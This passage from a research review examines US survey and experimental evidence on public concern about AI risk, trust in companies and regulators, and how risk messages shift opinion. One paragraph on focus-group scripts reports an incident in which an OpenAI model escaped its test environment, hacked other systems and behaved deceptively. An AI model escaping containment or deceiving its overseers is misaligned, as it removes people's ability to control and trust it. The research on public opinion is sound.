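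People who had used tools such as ChatGPT also tended to be less concerned (−0.26) and much more supportive (+0.86). Political party was not clearly related to either concern or support. Wanting scientists to understand every problem first is partly an expression of concern, so its link with concern explains little.

### Did trust fall when concern rose?

We cannot yet test whether distrust helped cause the jump in concern, because the available trend figures start too late. Gallup's earliest reading on trust in businesses dates from 2023, and Pew's comparison dates from 2024. The table shows Gallup's results on trust alongside its results on harm. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* reports a 10-point rise in trust from 2023 to 2025, and the 2023 figure is calculated from that rise.

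| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 21% | 31% | 27% |
| AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |

As the account predicts, expected harm fell while trust in businesses was rising, then rose when trust fell. The change in 2026 was sharpest among adults under 30, whose trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20% in a year while the share expecting more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. But among all adults, trust was still 6 points higher in 2026 than in 2023, yet expected harm was back at its 2023 level. Pew's measure of concern barely moved even while trust rose 10 points, so something other than trust in businesses must have kept concern high.

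The evidence from comparing the parties is also mixed. In spring 2025, Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI, yet in June the two parties were equally concerned about it. If distrust of regulators were the main source of concern, Democrats should have been clearly more worried, although Republicans may have other reasons for concern that offset their greater trust. The changes over time fit this explanation better. Republicans were the more concerned party in 2023 and the more distrustful one in 2024, and the gap in concern closed as they gained confidence in government and Democrats lost it.

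If distrust explains concern about AI, people should worry less in countries where they trust regulators more. Indians and South Koreans, who are far less concerned about AI than Americans, should be more confident that their governments can control it. Studies of Chinese opinion do not settle this, because Brauner and colleagues did not measure trust in government when they compared Chinese and German opinion, and the large survey in China measured trust in automated technology, not in regulators. Even a strong correlation across countries between trust and lower concern would be hard to interpret, because people who see little danger in AI may find it easy to believe that their government can handle it.

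### Does concern cause distrust?

People may also distrust AI companies because they already worry about AI. In *Trust in Risk Regulation*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) used three sets of British data on GM food to compare whether trust shapes attitudes or attitudes shape trust. Their results suggested that trust in regulators reflected how acceptable people found GM food rather than causing it. A general good or bad feeling accounted for much of the overlap between trust, perceived risk and perceived benefit. On this reading, distrust is another judgment that people make with the affect heuristic.

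Siegrist and Cvetkovich found that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit weakened when they held trust constant. This would happen if trust in the authorities made a technology seem both safer and more useful, but the same correlations would also fit the opposite explanation. In a review of the field, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) concludes that most studies are surveys that provide little evidence about causes, and calls for experiments.

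In one such experiment, some participants could read about an AI company's wrongdoing that didn't involve AI, such as false accounting, and then answer questions about AI's dangers. If trust affects concern, they should be more worried than people who read nothing. Other participants could read about an AI danger that was nobody's fault. If concern causes distrust, they should trust AI companies less.

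Both attitudes could instead reflect a wider distrust of institutions. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* describes a public that has become less deferential toward official judgments and more skeptical of them. In the AIMS survey, people who distrusted governments also tended to distrust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI technologies (0.62). These correlations are hard to explain if people assessed each separately, though they may partly reflect respondents who chose low numbers throughout.

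However, many people distrust one institution and trust another. In March 2025, 54% of Democrats and a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to do so, which means at least 18% trusted the EU but not their own country. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence that AI will act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The survey used an opt-in sample, but respondents were probably judging who was in charge, since a general suspicion of institutions would be unlikely to rise in one party and fall in the other when the presidency changed hands.

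### Promises and outside checks

If people judge AI by those who run it, safety promises from AI companies should reassure few Americans, because three in four have little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Promises are also risky under the asymmetry principle, since a company could lose more trust by breaking one than it had gained by keeping several. Outside checks should reassure people more, because an inspector who can block a release protects the public even if the company's executives care only about profit.

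Americans say they want such checks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the British survey on GM food, the conditions that mattered most for keeping trust in regulation included labels, public consultation, a test that could detect GM ingredients, and making companies liable for damage. These conditions have close equivalents for AI. In a Rutgers survey, for example, about three-quarters of Americans said employers, companies and schools should disclose when AI makes decisions about people or evaluates them. But support for a safeguard doesn't show that it would make people less worried, and labels could worry people by showing them how often AI is involved.

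An outside check also requires people to trust whoever does the checking. Because 67% of Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI effectively, federal approval might reassure many Republicans but few Democrats. An inspector trusted by members of both parties would be more useful, but one may not exist.

Researchers could test the prediction by having participants read about the same successful safety test, varying only whether the company, a federal agency or an independent laboratory ran it. A control group would read nothing. If the trust account is right, the company's test should barely change concern and the laboratory's should lower it, with the largest difference among people who distrust AI companies most.

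## How messages about AI risk change opinion

Surveys cannot easily show whether distrust, dread or expected harm comes first, but experiments can at least show what a particular message changes. Several teams have given people headlines, articles or arguments about AI and then asked for their opinions. The results support some of the advice to communicators based on these accounts better than the rest.

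### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some people object to warnings about human extinction because they think the warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

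Participants read five short news items about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items differed in content more than in tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed the ratings.

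| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
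| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction accounts for the number of tests because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, about three or four tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people think present harm is less serious. The catastrophic headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not clearly lower any rating of immediate harm. The only sign of such an effect was a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. The larger third experiment did not repeat this result, and its estimate makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

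But the critics also worry about attention and money, which are limited in a way that ratings are not. Someone could rate biased decisions 8 out of 10 before and after reading about extinction, yet talk only about extinction for the rest of the week. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to believe the distraction argument and has publicly dropped it. He distinguishes distraction in individuals' opinions from distraction among the groups that lobby over policy, and thinks neither has happened, but the experiments tested only individuals. They also do not show whether talk of present harm distracts people from extinction.

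The University of Zurich paper *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports experiments in which people worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. Specifically, participants thought immediate harm was more likely and that AI was more capable of causing it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the future catastrophes included human extinction. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, because a person who rates the impact of deepfakes at 9 can rate extinction only one point higher.

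The equal impact ratings fit poorly with the dread account, under which a fatal and uncontrollable hazard should have been rated higher. The results give the affect heuristic a little support. If the catastrophic headlines made people feel worse about AI in general, they should also have made immediate harm seem more plausible, and in the first experiment they did. The effect in the third experiment was smaller and could be due to chance.

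### Comparing good news with bad

The 1,330 people whose worries Palm and colleagues analyzed in May 2024 were also the control group for an experiment that the journal *Science Communication* published in 2025. They read only a short definition of AI. Another 829 people also read a mock news article on AI's benefits, and 877 read one on its risks. Both articles ran a little over 400 words and covered the same subjects. On education, for example, the benefits article promised lessons tailored to each student, and the risks article warned that students might no longer learn to write. The table shows how each article changed opinions, in points on seven-point scales.

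| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | no clear fall | +0.21 |
| Science can overcome almost any problem | no clear change | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear change | +0.31 |

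The reported effects on support for developing AI are the same as those in the second row. The risks article affected people's overall view of AI two to three times as much as the benefits article did, and only the risks article changed what they thought about science and caution.

Bad news also changed opinions more than good news in the environmental experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, though by a smaller margin. With the scientist and journalist versions combined, the negative text lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29.4 points and the positive text raised it by 20.5, a ratio of 1.4.

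These ratios cannot be used to estimate λ, the weight people give to losses relative to gains, because both experiments mainly asked people to predict AI's effects. Participants who give losses no extra weight would change their predictions just as much if they found the bad news more convincing.

The two environmental texts also covered different subjects. The positive one was about energy use in American buildings, which AI might cut by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% in combination with other policies. The negative one was about AI in general and compared its possible electricity use to Ireland's. Readers could reasonably find the comparison to a whole country more impressive than the savings in buildings.

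Part of the gap between the two texts' effects may come from the scale, which ran from −100 to +100. People who read nothing gave an average of 8.5, so the average could rise by at most 91.5 points but fall by as many as 108.5. The positive text produced 22% of the possible rise and the negative text 27% of the possible fall. Measured this way, the negative text's effect was 1.2 times the positive text's, rather than 1.4 times.

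The environmental experiment is a more useful test of the affect heuristic because Brodeur and colleagues also asked about things the texts did not discuss. The negative text lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. This need not reflect a general bad feeling about AI, since people who worry about the climate have good reason to connect environmental harm with harm to humanity. The positive text did not clearly change expectations for humanity, but it made people 8 points more likely to say they would pay for a chatbot. The efficient buildings it described have little to do with the quality of a chatbot, so this looks more like a good feeling about one kind of AI spreading to another.

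Shorter messages have less effect on opinion. In an earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, 58% of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read one sentence on how AI could improve lives and 55% of those who read one sentence on its dangers, including the end of humanity. Pictures of menacing movie robots made no difference. If concern came mostly from quick feelings, the pictures should have had some effect, although people may have treated them as fiction.

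The tone of a news article can also change how readers feel about the article without changing how they see the technology. *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) found that readers responded more favorably to positive articles about workplace robots than to negative ones, especially in their feelings. This response confirms that readers noticed the tone, but it doesn't show whether they saw the robots as safer or more useful.

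### Arguments for extinction risk

Most of the audience at the Harvard talk did not change their estimate of existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 61% of the 89 people who answered both surveys gave the same estimate each time, 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one. The audience seems to have moved much further than any of the readers above because its median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the average rose by only about 6 points.

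The median moved further because people chose from seven ranges. The researchers counted any answer from 40% to 60% as 50%, and any answer from 60% to 80% as 70%. The median went up by one range, which looks like a jump of 20 points even if some people only went from 58% to 62%.

The respondents were also an unusual group, drawn from about 180 people who had come to hear Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Only half of them completed both surveys, and those who left early may have been the least impressed. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just spent an hour on the dangers of AI may feel expected to give a high number. Soares also co-wrote the study. Respondents were told to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, so a high answer is compatible with thinking that governments will step in.

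Still, the pattern of changes fits the view that people respond to reasons they have not heard before. Estimates rose by an average of 12 points among people who knew a little about the subject beforehand, 10 among those who knew a moderate amount, and 3 among those who knew a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterward, and two gave a lower one.

Written arguments have had a much smaller effect on the general public. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, who estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or "substantially" disempower humanity. In the main poll, people read one of eleven arguments and then answered again. Their estimates rose by about 1.3% on average; 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the rest did not change it.

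One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling. Much of the change in such polls must therefore be noise, some of it from people who could not remember where they had previously set the slider.

In the first of these polls, each argument came with counterarguments, and the result reversed. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. The sample was tiny, but most message experiments give people only one side, while anyone who follows the news will hear both. The Harvard moderator also raised counterarguments, but Soares was there to answer them.

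### Jobs and children before extinction

An argument can convince people without making them want to act on it. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the results.

The test used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. The 1,063 American participants each answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages, and people picked the strongest and the weakest. A simple way to score such choices is:

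score = (times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) ÷ times shown

If people saw a message 100 times and picked it as the strongest 40 times and the weakest 15 times, it would score 0.25. Because people have to pick the strongest and weakest messages, they can't rate everything highly, as they often do on ordinary scales.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People were more likely to reject messages about inequality and mental health. Messages about extinction came last, and the theme ranked worst or second-worst in most demographic groups.

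A message ranked last could still have an effect, because participants had to call some messages the weakest even if all 18 had alarmed them. They were also predicting their own behavior, which people do badly. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, far more people said they were willing to sign a petition than signed one.

People may find jobs the most compelling theme and still not call a senator about it. In the foundation's own focus groups, people cared a great deal about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

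*From Catastrophic to Concrete* explains the poor result for extinction messages partly by people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, but acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of this for AI. The other experiments suggest that people don't simply ignore such messages. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines made catastrophe seem more possible, and some of the Harvard audience raised their estimates. People can come to believe that a catastrophe is possible and still find their children's safety a better reason to write to a politician.

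The foundation hopes that independent audits, safety tests before release and other rules prompted by everyday harm will later protect people from catastrophes too. It was looking for persuasive messages, and its scoring does not reward accuracy, so a message that scores well may not be informative. A claim that AI will soon take half of all jobs might score higher than a careful summary of the evidence, which so far rules out large-scale job losses.

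### Fear and a way to respond

Fear appeals are messages that describe a threat in order to change what people think or do. Research on health campaigns suggests that these messages should cover how bad and how likely the threat is, and what people can do about it. According to *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, messages about risk often leave out the solution, which may be a key reason people respond badly to them.

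Solutions are harder to offer in messages about AI risk than in messages about smoking, where a smoker frightened of cancer can quit. People frightened of superintelligence can do little alone, so the most a message can usually offer is a policy to support, and readers must then believe that the policy would work.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans that comes close to testing this. The experiment compared people who read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about existential risk from AI with a control group. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most. It increased the share who chose the highest of seven risk levels from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who chose the lowest to a third of the control group's. But people found it less credible, which limited its effect.

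All three articles increased support for regulating AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Those readers were also more inclined to think regulation would be effective. The fearful article had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. So fear did not leave people feeling that nothing could be done, a reaction that researchers on fear appeals might have worried about.

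The result also bears on the dread account, which implies that people should be calmer when they know someone can control the danger. The hopeful article still raised perceived risk, though less than the fearful one did. People who had given little thought to extinction were evidently more worried by learning of the problem than reassured by learning of a solution.

The articles differed in more than their emotional tone, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of offering a response to the danger. A better-controlled experiment would give everyone the same warning and give half of them an extra paragraph about a law that could reduce the danger.

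### Warnings from executives and experts

The cue account predicts that the same warning will work better from some people than from others. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports signs of this in focus groups where people recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

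For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event, the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. This version persuaded both liberals and conservatives. Most participants had not heard of the incident, which may be why that summer's disclosures barely showed up in national polls.

A real event gives people a reason to worry no matter who describes it, so the contrast favors the expected-harm explanation over the cue explanation. But Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August version also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and the firm wanted an argument for safety rules that would persuade both sides. A randomized comparison of the two scripts would be cheap and worth doing.

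Expert opinion can lower concern as well as raise it. Of the eleven arguments in the informal polls, the one from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates. A reader of the results pointed out that this was likely because the argument implied experts put the risk at around 5%. The median participant had started at 11%, so participants who took the experts seriously had reason to lower their estimates.

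*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found in two experiments that telling people about a scientific consensus increased support for AI with social benefits. *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025) tested stories in which a medical scientist explained the values behind their work on AI, and linked them to greater trust in scientists. Neither result shows that people became less worried about AI's dangers.

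### Outside the survey

Most of these studies measured opinion soon after people finished reading or listening. Brodeur and colleagues leave the question of how long their effects last to future research. The best evidence on duration comes from Battiston and colleagues, who found that the effect of the political statements in their experiment on demand for intervention had disappeared after about two months. This is one experiment on policy views, and concern might fade faster or slower.

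Survey experiments also make people pay attention. The *Science Communication* experiment excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article's page, but outside a survey, many people would have scrolled past the article.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which chatbots tried to change people's political views, with little effect. It concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how far chatbots can persuade people, because users cannot be forced into a political conversation. The experiment tested chatbots rather than news articles and did not concern AI risk, but it is a reason to treat an effect of 0.8 points on a seven-point scale as closer to an article's maximum effect than to its usual one.

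Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than these experiments measured. Nobody in them read about AI every day for months, as many Americans did in 2023. An article whose effect fades within weeks could still matter if another arrives before the effect has worn off.

### Informing, calming and mobilizing

Communicators who want to inform people should measure whether readers' beliefs become more accurate, regardless of whether their concern rises or falls. Few studies have. In a pilot for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of several one-sentence definitions, and their understanding improved. The two best definitions also made people less likely to describe AI as conscious. Everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice.

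The definitions show how hard it is to inform people about AI briefly. They described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. That is a fair account of how AI works, but it would not prepare anyone for a system that writes software or breaks into a company's servers. A short explanation of how AI works also needs examples of what current systems can do.

Facts can also make people feel less informed. People who read any of Brodeur's texts rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment about 4 to 5 points lower than those who read nothing. They may have realized how much they did not know. Writers who want to inform readers would do best to describe both the energy AI uses and the energy it might save, then test what readers learned with factual questions. This recommendation rests mostly on common sense, since no experiment here tested whether a balanced text gives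 readers more accurate beliefs than a one-sided one.

There is good evidence that positive articles improve opinion of AI in the short run, but no evidence that the improvement lasts. The benefits article in *Science Communication* did not reduce readers' desire for federal regulation, so companies should not expect hopeful stories to replace safeguards. FrameWorks Institute advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. This advice is plausible and fits what the dread account says about control. However, the hopeful article on extinction suggests that reassurance can alarm people who were not worried to begin with, so reassurance is safest when it addresses a worry people already have.

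Communicators who want people to act should probably start with a harm that people recognize and then name a specific remedy. The Seismic Foundation's ranking supports starting with a recognized harm. The evidence for naming a remedy is weaker and comes from Engagious, whose conservative participants were more receptive to particular measures, such as making companies report dangerous incidents, than to "more regulation". Some liberals liked the measures but doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them, so a campaign may also need to explain who would enforce them. Researchers could test whether this approach produces action by sending different messages to randomly chosen groups and counting how many people in each group contact their representative over the following month.
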